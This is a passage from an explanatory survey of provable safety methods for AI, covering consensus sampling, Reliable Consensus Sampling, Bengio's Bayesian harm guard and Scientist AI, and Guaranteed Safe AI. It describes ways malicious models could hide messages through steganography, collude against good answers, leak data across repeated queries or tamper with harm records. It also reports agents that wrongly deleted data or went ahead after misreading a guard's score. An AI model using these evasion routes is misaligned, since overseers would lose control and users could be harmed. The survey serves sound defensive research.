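If most of the models are safe, malicious models can lower Z only to a certain level. Suppose two of three models are safe and s is 2. The two smallest probabilities for any answer then include at least one from a safe model, so g(y) is at least half the smaller of the two safe models' probabilities. If those smaller probabilities add up to 0.2 over all answers, Z is at least 0.1. The program then abstains at most about 35% of the time after ten rounds and 4% after 30.

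Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other rule can beat consensus sampling on both abstention and worst-case risk. Any different rule that answers just as often must give some answer a higher probability than consensus sampling does. The s models that give that answer the lowest probability might be the safe ones, so the other rule has a higher worst-case risk.

They tested the procedure with Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images as sequences of tokens. Two of the three sources were ordinary copies of the model. The third used a published steganographic scheme to hide a made-up 20-digit card number in each picture, and a decoder recovered the full number from all 150 pictures this source generated. Picking a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. The table compares the results for 30 prompts with the formula's predictions.

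| Rounds allowed (R) | Abstentions observed | Abstentions predicted | Pictures with a hidden number returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 23% | 25% | 0 |
| 3 | 10% | 12.5% | 0 |
| 4 | 0% | 6% | 0 |

The predictions follow from the test's setup. The two ordinary sources have identical distributions, and the third gives almost all of their pictures a probability of zero. The mean of the two smallest probabilities is half the ordinary one, so Z is 0.5. The observed rates differ from the predictions by no more than chance allows for 30 prompts. Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as a sanity check. Because two copies of one model overlap completely, it doesn't show how the procedure would work with models from different developers.

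### Little overlap in long answers

Consensus sampling grew out of earlier work on copyright. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) divide the training data so that each protected work appears in only one half, and train a model on each half. They then combine the models to favour only outputs to which both assign high probability. A model that was not trained on a work is extremely unlikely to reproduce it, so the combined model rarely does either.

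Vyas and colleagues also measured the difference between such models by training pairs of language models with the same method on separate parts of a collection of web text. The difference averaged 0.23 bits per token for a pair with 350 million parameters each, and 0.51 bits for a pair with 125 million. A difference of 0.23 bits corresponds to an overlap of about 85% on a single token. If the models had to agree in this way at every token, a 100-token answer would pass only about once in seven million attempts. Comparing whole answers is less strict than comparing token by token, but Kalai and colleagues accept that the overlap between ordinary language models may still shrink exponentially as answers get longer, which they call a crucial limitation.

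A further problem arises with models that reason before answering, because an answer's true probability is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it, which is too long to compute. The program could instead compare the reasoning and the answer together, but the overlap would be even smaller.

The procedure is easier to use when answers are short and tightly constrained, such as a yes-or-no decision, a chemical formula or a person's name. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest making the models more alike. For example, several large models could write short hints for a small model, which would then write the answer. The small model is probably too weak to hide anything.

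Kalai and colleagues also suggest multiplying the acceptance ratio by 2ᴸ, up to a maximum of 1. With L at 5, the chance of returning an answer in each round could rise from 0.01 to as much as 0.32, at which point the program would abstain only about 2% of the time after ten rounds. The bound on risk would be 32 times weaker. They argue that the real risk may be much lower than the bound, because an attacker who can't see the safe models' probabilities is unlikely to exploit them perfectly. That may be true, but the theorem guarantees only the weaker bound.

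Later copyright research avoids abstention by relying on one model that the developer already trusts, instead of treating all the models alike. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) limits how far each next-token distribution can depart from the trusted model's, and these small limits add up to a limit for the whole output. The program always produces an answer, but the developer has to know which model is safe. The limit also applies to the average departure, so a particular rare output could still become much more likely than it is under the trusted model.

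Requiring agreement can also lower the quality of answers. If the most capable model finds an excellent answer that the others would never write, the program will almost certainly reject it. Kalai and colleagues regard this as unavoidable, since a "lone 'genius' model" could also be the malicious one.

### Risk over repeated use

Returning few dangerous outputs does not fully settle the problem of hidden messages, because a malicious model might still influence which harmless-looking answer the user receives. Kalai and colleagues bound this influence too. They prove that the program's output has exactly the same distribution as the output of a different procedure. In that procedure the safe models write R drafts, and the unsafe models can then affect only which draft comes out, or whether the program abstains. That is a choice among R + 1 options, which can convey at most

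log₂(R + 1) bits

With R at 10, the limit is about 3.5 bits per answer, far less than the 67 bits of a 20-digit card number. But twenty answers could convey up to 69 bits, enough for the whole number.

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that the copyright method has the equivalent problem. A model can satisfy the definition proposed by Vyas and colleagues, which covers only one prompt at a time, and still reveal a few bits of its training data with each prompt. A user who sends a fixed series of prompts can then recover a protected work word for word.

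The risk of unsafe answers adds up in the same way, so an operator would need a bound much lower than 0.001 on each step for an AI agent that takes hundreds of steps in one task. Some harms also don't correspond to any set of unsafe outputs. For example, a model might treat one group of people worse than another even if each answer is acceptable on its own.

### Whether the safe models are safe

If every model in the group produces an unsafe answer, the program will return it. The bound is only useful when the safe models' risk is tiny, because the theorem multiplies that risk by R. In his talk, Adam Kalai puts the chance of jailbreaking a current model at perhaps 5%. With an R of 10, that gives a nearly useless bound of 50%. Some jailbreaks also work on many models at once, so the models would fail together. Kalai thinks the method suits harms that an aligned model should almost never cause,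 such as hiding messages or planting flaws in code.

Even for those harms, the defence works only if the models are unlikely to fail in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, more so among accurate models and models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. Both papers studied errors on test questions, so they are only indirect evidence about backdoors or hidden messages. But an operator who wants the models' answers to overlap will be tempted to choose models with similar training, and those are the most likely to share a flaw.

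Agreement between models is weaker evidence of a correct answer on hard questions. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a panel of four models from different families that answers only when all four agree. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the panel answered 85% of the questions and got 99.5% of those right, compared with 95.6% when it answered everything. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, only 77% of its unanimous answers were right, because the models shared too many errors for agreement to be strong evidence. The panel voted on final answers and did not compare probabilities, so these figures do not measure consensus sampling.

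### Reliable Consensus Sampling

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* that consensus sampling abstains too often to be practical. Abstaining may be sensible when a request is dangerous, but it doesn't help someone who wants a program written or a medical question answered. The researchers also point out that unsafe models can work together to give good answers very low probabilities, which makes consensus sampling reject those answers. Their version, Reliable Consensus Sampling, never abstains.

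The first R rounds are the same as before, except that the program keeps each rejected draft and its acceptance ratio. If every round fails, the program enters what Cui and colleagues call the trace phase. It takes the s drafts with the highest ratios, or all R drafts if R is less than s. For each one, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the models gave it, and it returns the draft with the highest total. It uses the largest probabilities because unsafe models cannot lower them by giving a good answer a low probability.

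The bound on risk now has an extra term:

P(unsafe answer) ≤ R × μ + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ

Here μ is the average risk of the safe models and ρ is the chance that the trace phase returns something unsafe. Cui and colleagues call the extra term negligible because (1 − Z)ᴿ shrinks towards zero as R grows. It does shrink for a fixed Z, but R has to be much larger than 1/Z before the term is small. The table shows both parts of the bound when μ is one in a million.

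| Overlap (Z) | Rounds (R) | R × μ | Extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.00001 | 0.028 × ρ |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.00001 | 0.90 × ρ |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.37 × ρ |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00004 × ρ |

With low overlap and ten rounds, the bound is therefore little better than ρ, and the theorem places no limit on ρ. Even with an overlap of 0.3, the extra term is the larger unless ρ is below about one in 3,000. Running 1,000 rounds makes the extra term small but also multiplies the safe models' risk by 1,000.

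The trace phase can also make an unsafe output much more likely. Take the unsafe output from the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.0001 and 0.0001. Suppose that the two safe models otherwise write long, varied answers, each at least 10,000 times less likely under the other safe model, and that the malicious model never writes those answers. Their acceptance ratios are then at most 0.00015, below the unsafe output's 0.0006. If the program drafts the unsafe output in any of the ten rounds, that output has the highest ratio of all the drafts. It also has the highest total in the trace phase, because one model gives it a probability of 0.5, so the program returns it. The chance of drafting it at least once is about 84%. Ordinary consensus sampling would almost always abstain here and would return the unsafe output at most 0.1% of the time.

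In simulations, Cui and colleagues report much better results for their method than for the original. They built the safe models' distributions from the outputs of three small Qwen models on two sets of harmful requests, and altered those distributions to represent unsafe models. They repeated each experiment 8,000 times. The table gives averages over settings in which the unsafe models were a minority, made up half of the group, or colluded. The figures for responses from unsafe models are what remains after subtracting the other two rows.

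| Outcome | Consensus sampling | Reliable Consensus Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Response from a safe model | 12.6% | 77.4% |
| Response from an unsafe model | 11.7% | 22.6% |
| Abstention | 75.8% | 0% |

Most of the improvement comes from answering prompts on which the original method would have abstained. The new method also returned about twice as many responses from unsafe models, but 77% of its responses came from safe models, compared with 52% for the original. Which comparison matters depends on how much damage an unsafe response does relative to the value of an answer, as in the general rule for deciding when to refuse.

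Neither comparison measures harm directly, because the experiments recorded which model wrote a response and did not judge its content. An unsafe model can write a good answer, and consensus sampling will probably accept it if it is also likely under the safe models. The theorem by Kalai and colleagues limits the probability of dangerous outputs, whichever model writes them, and these simulations did not test that limit.

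*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* also adds a feedback step. When someone later judges a response unsafe, the program finds the model that gave it the highest probability and leaves that model out of similar tasks in future. In the simulations, about 90% of the models identified this way were unsafe. The step could help with harms that people eventually notice, such as a planted flaw that an attacker exploits, but not with a hidden message that nobody finds.

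Operators who can't accept frequent abstentions have a safer option than the trace phase. When the rounds run out, they could pass the prompt to the single model they have most reason to trust, much as Anthropic sends blocked requests to a less capable Claude model. The extra term in the bound would then be (1 − Z)ᴿ times that model's risk. The answers might be worse, and the operator would have to be right about which model to trust, but a malicious model elsewhere in the group could not determine what the user receives.

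## Rejecting actions by the worst plausible estimate of harm

An operator can estimate how much harm a proposed action would do instead of waiting for several models to agree. But an estimate can be confident and wrong, like the PocketOS agent's assumption that it was deleting only test data. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a separate predictor that accounts for every theory the evidence leaves plausible. A guard then rejects the action if a cautious estimate of harm based on those theories exceeds a threshold.

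### A committee with one right member

Bengio and colleagues explain the idea by imagining a committee of experts. Each member has a theory of how the world works. All the theories fit the evidence equally well and one is right, but nobody knows which. When someone proposes an action, each member gives a probability that it will cause harm. If the committee averages these probabilities, a lone member who foresees a disaster barely changes the result, even if that member is right. Taking the highest probability is safer, because the right member's estimate can't be above it.

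Real theories are not all equally plausible, so the method weights them by Bayes' rule. Each theory τ starts with a prior probability P(τ), which the predictor updates on the data D:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(τ | D) is called the posterior. Suppose a certain kind of deletion destroys needed data 1 time in 100 under one theory and 1 time in 10 under another, and each theory has a prior of 50%. After 20 harmless deletions, the posterior of the second theory is 13%. The average risk of the next deletion, weighted by the posteriors, is then about 2%, but a cautious guard would still use the second theory's figure of 10%.

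### The bound for independent data

The mathematics is simplest when the observations are independent draws from one source. Bengio and colleagues also assume that the theories can be put in a list, possibly an endless one, that no two of them are identical, and that the list includes the true theory, τ*, with a prior above zero. For a proposed action x, the guard looks for the theory τ̃ that maximises

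P(τ | D) × P(harm | x, τ, D)

This product favours theories that are both plausible and pessimistic. Bengio and colleagues prove that, once there is enough data,

P(harm | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(harm | x, τ̃, D)

With enough data, the true theory τ* has the highest posterior. The product for τ̃ is at least as large as the product for τ*, and the posterior of τ̃ is no higher, so the harm probability under τ̃ must be at least as high as under τ*.

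For example, suppose an agent wants to delete a storage volume and three theories remain.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| The volume holds only test data | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| The volume also holds some customer files, which have other backups | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| The volume holds the live database and its only recent backups | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The products are 0.0009, 0.0018 and 0.009, so the guard uses the third theory and estimates the risk at 90%. The average over all three theories is only 1.2%.

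The theorem does not specify how much data is enough, so a guard can't determine whether it has enough. Independence is also unrealistic for agents, because what an agent observes depends on its earlier actions.

### The bound for dependent data

Without independence, the posterior of the true theory need not approach 1, and bad luck can push it down, but it rarely falls far. Bengio and colleagues show that the expected value of 1 / P(τ* | D) never rises as data come in. They compare it to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to make money on. Such a stock has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten times its starting price, because otherwise a buyer could expect a profit by waiting for that moment and selling. By the same reasoning, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ × P(τ*).

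The guard can therefore discard very implausible theories with little risk of losing the true one. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. The bound is then

P(harm | x, τ*, D) ≤ the highest P(harm | x, τ, D) among the theories kept at level α

In the example, the guard keeps only the first theory when α is 0.1, because the second has a posterior of 0.09, below the required 0.099. It then estimates the risk at 0.1%. When α is 0.05, it keeps two theories and estimates 2%. When α is 0.005, it keeps all three and estimates 90%.

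If the guard rejects actions with an estimated risk above 5%, only the last setting stops the deletion. But the rejection threshold matters as much as α. Under the decision rule for refusals, a designer who thinks losing the database is 1,000 times as bad as the deletion is useful should reject any action with a risk above about 0.1%. The guard would then stop the agent even if it used the plain average of 1.2%.

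### What the guarantee is worth

The dependent-data bound holds as long as the true theory is among those kept. Bengio and colleagues prove that this is so at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ, if α is less than δ × P(τ*). Choosing the smallest δ that this allows gives a guarantee of

1 − α / P(τ*)

If the true theory had a prior of 0.05 and α is 0.01, the guarantee is 1 − 0.01/0.05, or 0.8. If α is 0.1, the formula gives −1, so there is no guarantee.

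| α | Guarantee if the true theory's prior is 0.05 | Guarantee if it is 1 in 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | none |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | none |
| 0.001 | 0.98 | none |
| 0.0001 | 0.998 | 0.90 |

A guarantee of 0.8 means there is at least an 80% chance that the guard never underestimates the true risk of any action at any step, however long the agent runs. This is stronger than an 80% confidence interval from a fixed number of samples, which holds only for one test.

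But nobody knows which theory is true, so nobody knows its prior. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, an earlier post, Bengio suggests making the prior proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length of the theory in some formal language. A true theory 100 bits long would have a prior of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and a 90% guarantee would need an α ten times smaller. A guard that keeps theories this improbable would nearly always find one that predicts disaster.

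### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a small simulated game. At each step, an agent chooses one of ten arms, like the levers of slot machines, and receives a random reward. An arm's average reward depends on its ten known features and on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones. If any reward exceeds a set level, the machine explodes and the episode ends, which counts as a death, so the arms that give the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guard rejects every arm.

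Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, and all have the same prior. The agent updates the posterior after each reward, and a guard forbids any arm whose estimated chance of explosion exceeds a threshold C. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes at each of several thresholds. For comparison, one guard had access to the true theory, which no real guard would have.

| Guard | Deaths | Reward |
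|---|---|---|
| Uses the true theory | Near zero at low C, frequent at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with the average |
| Uses the average over all theories | Zero at low C, frequent at higher C | Generally lower than with the true theory |
| Dependent-data bound, α near 1 | Frequent, because it rarely rejects an arm | Higher, until early deaths reduce it at C = 0.1 |
| Dependent-data bound, middling α | Similar to the average, sometimes higher | Similar to the average, sometimes lower |
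| Dependent-data bound, α near 0 | Low, even at higher C | Low, because it rejects almost every arm |
| Independent-data bound | About the same as with α near 0 | About the same as with α near 0 |

Even the guard with perfect knowledge let the agent die often at C = 0.1, because the threshold applies to each action separately. If every action has a 10% chance of explosion, the chance of dying within 25 steps is about 93%.

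The cautious bound did not clearly beat the plain average. It hardly could have in this game, because the simulation drew the hidden list from the agent's starting prior, which made the average the right estimate. Caution should help when the prior is wrong, but the experiment did not test that case.

In a separate run with no guard and no explosions, Bengio and colleagues checked how often the bound was at least as high as the true risk. With large α, this happened far more often than guaranteed, but mainly for arms that were not very dangerous. For arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, the bound was usually too low. A guard can therefore be right about most actions but still underestimate the harm of the dangerous ones it is meant to stop.

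### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The bandit problem involves few enough theories that a computer can calculate every posterior exactly. For an agent acting in the real world, the plan is to train a neural network to estimate them. But a network that can predict the effects of an agent's actions might develop goals of its own and understate the harm from actions that serve them.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a design meant to prevent this, called Scientist AI, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Several of them work at LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025. The predictor at the centre of the design only estimates probabilities. Separate code, which people can audit, selects which outputs to release and which tools to use, and it queries the predictor for the risk of each step.

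A chatbot learns to continue human text, and Bengio and colleagues argue that it can pick up human drives in the process, including self-preservation. Scientist AI would instead learn from records labelled by source. A record counts as a fact only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Almost everything else is recorded as something that somebody said. In one of the paper's examples, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards becomes the statement that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ made this claim in 2025, which is true whether or not the Earth is flat.

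For each such record, the training must include "the claim is true" as one possible explanation of why somebody made it. The predictor can then estimate whether a claim is true, separately from what a person would say about it. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour facts as explanations, because one fact can account for what many people wrote in many places.

The training must also never reward the predictor for the effects of its predictions. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail could cause a run on the bank. If developers kept whichever version of the predictor had the best record after release, they would favour self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training on a fixed dataset. Developers may add what happens after release to a later predictor's training data, but only as ordinary labelled records.

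They also state this requirement mathematically. For any rearrangement of future events that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, training should treat a predictor and its rearranged counterpart alike. The exact Bayesian posterior passes a similar test, because no such rearrangement changes its answers. In a simple example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast sets the chance of each move, anywhere between 25% and 75%. A predictor with this symmetry can't always steer the number towards +10, because it would have to pull equally towards −10. It could still steer towards zero, which stays in place when up and down are swapped. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

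### The guard and its threshold

The guard compares the chance of a harmful event H if the system releases a prediction with the chance if it withholds it:

increase in risk = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold)

Here Q is the predictor's estimate, and logit p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). The system withholds the prediction if the increase reaches a set threshold. The same test can apply to an agent's actions if there is a safe default.

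This scale measures relative changes. Raising the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.3% adds about 1.1, and so does raising it from 10% to 25%, although the second change adds 75 times as much risk. A designer who cares about expected damage would also need to check the absolute probability.

The 2026 design also uses one estimate that blends all the theories, instead of the highest plausible one. Uncertainty about a hazard still raises this estimate, and Bengio and colleagues recommend a cautious threshold, but an unlikely theory that predicts disaster has much less influence than it did in 2024. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) contains a way to restore the older rule. If the predictor reports a range of probabilities, the guard can use the upper end to decide whether to deploy, abstain or defer.

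### The chance of training a dangerous predictor

A predictor might still turn out dangerous by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if releasing its guarded answers would raise the chance of H, over the whole period of use, by more than a set limit. They then bound the probability that training produces one:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

All possible predictors are sorted into bands by training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks among the randomly initialised networks in any one band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous share of any band. If R_shell were 10⁻¹² and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity.

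The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether the two factors are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together. In their example, a guard for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They argue that C_bad should be small too, because nothing in the training rewards harm.

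They present the chatbot figure only as a rough guide, and the theorem does not assume independence. But independence is a poor guide here, because a predictor that generally underrates the harm of flattery would misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. The share of such predictors could be nearer 1%. The paper's appendix describes the problem mathematically: its estimate of rarity can break down if the harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss. Earlier evidence that similar guards and models share their mistakes is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

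The bound also measures danger by the exact posterior rather than by real-world risk, so a predictor could count as safe and still allow a harm that the training data gave no sign of. The 2024 bound does cover the true risk, but it assumes that the guard has exact posteriors and uses the highest plausible estimate. The 2026 guard does neither, so the two results do not yet combine into one guarantee.

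### What the argument assumes

The paper states its assumptions in several sections. Some entries in the right-hand column are tests that Bengio and colleagues suggest, and the others follow from what each assumption claims.

| Assumption | Can anyone test it? |
|---|---|
| At least one theory in the set is correct, and every theory has a prior above zero | No. Bengio and colleagues argue that language, mathematics and code can express any scientific theory |
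| The data eventually reveal how the world works | No, because this concerns an endless supply of data |
| The future follows the same causal laws as the past | Not in advance |
| Nobody has rigged the prior or the data | In part, by audit |
| Training uses only correctly labelled records | Yes, by checking samples |
| The loss is lowest only at the exact posterior | Yes, by proof, once there is a specific loss |
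| The training code contains no reward for consequences | Yes, by inspection |
| Training treats rearranged futures alike | Hardly, from behaviour alone |
| Training considers whether each claim is true, and includes enough questions about harm | Yes, by inspection |
| With enough computing, the network approaches the posterior | Only on problems small enough to solve exactly |
| Facts, and not only people's statements, explain the data | Yes, by examining the explanations that the system generates |
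| The network understands statements as people intend them | Yes, with paraphrases, translations and contradictions |
| The harm requires many coordinated errors | Case by case, for each kind of harm |
| Dangerous predictors are rare in every band | Tests can refute this but not confirm it |
| Training does not favour dangerous predictors, or reach kinds that could not occur at the start | Tests can refute this but not confirm it |
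| A guard with the exact posterior would be safe over the whole period of use | Someone must check or assume this for each harm and each use |
| Withholding an answer is the safe choice | Case by case |
| The predictor keeps no memory between questions, and the code around it follows explicit rules | Yes, by inspection |

Most of the testable assumptions concern how engineers build the system. The two assumptions about dangerous predictors keep the bound small, but Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody can compute either factor directly. They propose training many networks and searching for dangerous ones with similar loss. Finding many would disprove the claim that they are rare, but finding none would leave the same doubt as any test that finds no problems.

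The assumption about the whole period of use is easy to overlook. If each of 1,000 answers raised the logit of harm by 0.01 and the increases added up, the odds of harm would rise by a factor of about 22,000, even though no single answer came near the threshold. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a risk budget to use over time.

They also give a simpler result that does not assume dangerous predictors are rare. If the network comes close enough to the posterior, and a guard with the exact posterior would be safe, the real system is also safe. This version drops both factors, but it applies only after training has succeeded.

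### Objections and replies

**The true theory may be missing.** Every bound from 2024 assumes that the true theory is in the set. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the guard considers only that a coin lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time, but the coin is fair. The posterior then swings forever between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other. In the independent case, they can replace the true theory with whichever theories come closest to it, but the guard then bounds the risk according to those theories, not the true one. Bengio would make the set as wide as possible by writing theories as computer programs of any length. A wide set can make the guard overcautious, because 999 safe deletions don't rule out a theory that the thousandth will destroy everything. Bengio and colleagues list this kind of overcaution as an open problem and suggest that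 a human mentor could show the system which actions are safe.

Nobody can compute the posteriors, so a neural network has to estimate them, and it can go wrong in several ways. The serious danger is that it overlooks a plausible theory, because the guard could then confidently approve a disastrous action. Bengio is not very worried about slightly inaccurate probabilities, which more training can correct, or about false theories that look plausible, which only make the guard too cautious. Sampling from the network doesn't reveal the missing theories, since it almost never generates them. Bengio's answer is to search more widely than the network would, and to have it learn every theory in the scientific literature, so that it misses only what people have missed too. The 2026 paper adds safety margins and abstention, but its safety argument doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing.

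**Harm is hard to define.** Bengio would describe harm in ordinary language, perhaps through a democratic process, and have the system consider every plausible reading. He prefers this to having people label examples of harm, because a system could fit the examples without capturing what people meant. The 2026 paper leaves the choice of H to people. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand determined optimisation would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human intentions. They argue that H need not be perfect, because it affects only the guard and the predictor never learns to pursue it. This addresses the worry about the predictor, but the agent under guard does have goals and may find harmful actions that H fails to cover. The 2024 paper lists as an open problem how to ensure that the agent has not learned to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

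**The agent may tamper with the record of harm.** One theory might predict when harm happens, and another when the system records harm. While the recording works, the two make the same predictions, so no amount of data can separate them. If an agent disables the recording, the evidence begins to favour the second theory, in which unrecorded harm doesn't count. Bengio and colleagues reply that a guard with a small enough α will very probably keep both theories until the first act of tampering. The guard can reject that act if the first theory counts tampering itself as harm. But it has to reject the first attempt, and it needs the low α that made the bandit guard reject almost everything.

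**Agents may misread the guard.** *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an agent handling an appeal to restore a video. The agent consulted the harm predictor SafePred, which returned a risk of 0.0. It concluded that it had met all the conditions for filing the dispute and went ahead with the same action as before. Scientist AI is a different system, but any guard that reports a score could cause this mistake, because a low estimate of one kind of harm does not show that an action is correct or permitted. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining a predictor such as Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls.

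**The guard may need too much computing and be too slow.** In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says that the guard must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. It would therefore need computing on the scale of the leading models, in addition to what the agent uses. The 2026 design also rules out starting from an existing language model, because that model might already have absorbed human goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that the same architectures, data and computing that produce ordinary language models should be enough, but nobody has tested this yet. Checking each action also takes time, so they propose doing most of the computation in advance by training a network to give quick estimates.

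### LawZero's progress by late 2026

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the safety argument as evidence that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of hidden goals in the predictor, but a guard that withholds answers still makes a system less useful. According to the announcement, the argument also does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents that developers build around the predictor.

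LawZero has not published a working prototype of Scientist AI, so there are no results to report. In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed conceptual papers and an experiment on whether language models can detect disturbances to their own activations. Patriquin (2026) reported in July, in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, that LawZero had about 40 staff and had not settled on a final product. Its immediate goal was to build a guard that companies could attach to existing models.

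In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing to train and evaluate the project's core components at scale. In September, the Canadian and German governments committed C$300 million, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. These products are meant to estimate the risk of actions by systems such as Claude and Gemini, and block actions above a risk threshold.

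## Proofs of safety relative to a model of the world

Bengio's predictor would be a neural network, and it rests on several untestable assumptions. A related group of proposals relies on a mathematical description of the relevant part of the world, which people can read and dispute, and a proof that the AI system is safe according to that description. Dalrymple and colleagues named this group Guaranteed Safe AI.

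### One guarantee from three parts

A system qualifies if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. Three parts produce the guarantee. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect what happens. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against both and produces evidence that other people can audit. The guarantee can take this form:

for every world m that the model allows, P(the system violates the specification | m) ≤ ε

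If ε is zero, the verifier has proved that no violation can happen in any of those worlds. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker results, such as an estimate of ε that becomes correct with enough computation. They want the specification to reflect the risks society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The AI can remain a black box if the verifier checks only the actions the AI proposes.

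A verifier needs a world model to prove things about the consequences of a program's outputs. Without one, it can prove things only about inputs and outputs, such as which commands the program will send.

Dalrymple and colleagues give each part its own scale of rigor, so a 5 in one column is not comparable to a 5 in another. Fuzzing, in the last column, means feeding a program many generated inputs to try to make it fail.

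| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomly filled templates |
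| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic in which neural networks supply some concepts | Fuzzing from outside |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world | Parts that AI wrote and people audited | Fuzzing that also uses internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
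| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known rate of coverage |
| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the chance of failure, or a full proof |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Only verifiers at level 8 or above give what Dalrymple and colleagues call strong guarantees. They consider level 9 enough for full proofs, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof that no person could follow.

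### The model of a power grid

A controller for a power grid is a good example of how the parts fit together. A European grid keeps its frequency close to 50 hertz by matching supply to demand, and a large deviation can cause a blackout. Suppose that an AI system corrects the supply once a second. Let x be the deviation from 50 hertz, u the effect of the AI's correction, and w the effect of everything else, such as people switching on kettles. A toy model, with invented numbers, is

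x_next = x + u + w, where w is between −0.1 and 0.1

The model gives no probability for any value of w within that range. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach, which computer scientists call nondeterminism, for people and other things too complicated to predict. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe for every value in the range. The model is sound if everything that actually happens is something it allows, and it can be sound without being precise, so nobody needs to know what each household is doing.

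Engineers already write such models by hand for aircraft controllers. For more complicated systems, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write them as programs for people to audit, or that a computer could learn them from data, for example with Bayesian estimates of the kind Bengio proposes. A single system can combine models of different rigour, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of its customers.

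### The forbidden states

The simplest specification for the grid is that x must stay between −1 and 1. This is a level 3 specification, a hand-written rule for one limited property.

A specification that only requires a power grid's frequency to stay steady is incomplete, because a controller could meet it by cutting off a city whenever demand rose. The engineers would have to add a rule against disconnecting customers, and then look for other loopholes. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate when the system it governs is good at planning.

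Some specifications are easier to write for a whole system than for its components. Nobody can define exactly what it means for a self-driving car's camera software to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but engineers can define a collision. Similarly, the grid specification doesn't cover how well the AI forecasts demand.

The task is much harder for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues consider instead requiring that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but a verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

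### The certificate and its check

Suppose the grid controller is a small neural network N, trained to remove about half of any deviation x each second. Its output won't be exactly −0.5x, but a program can compute limits on the output over a whole range of inputs. Say these limits show that N(x) is within 0.15 of −0.5x for every x between −0.6 and 0.6.

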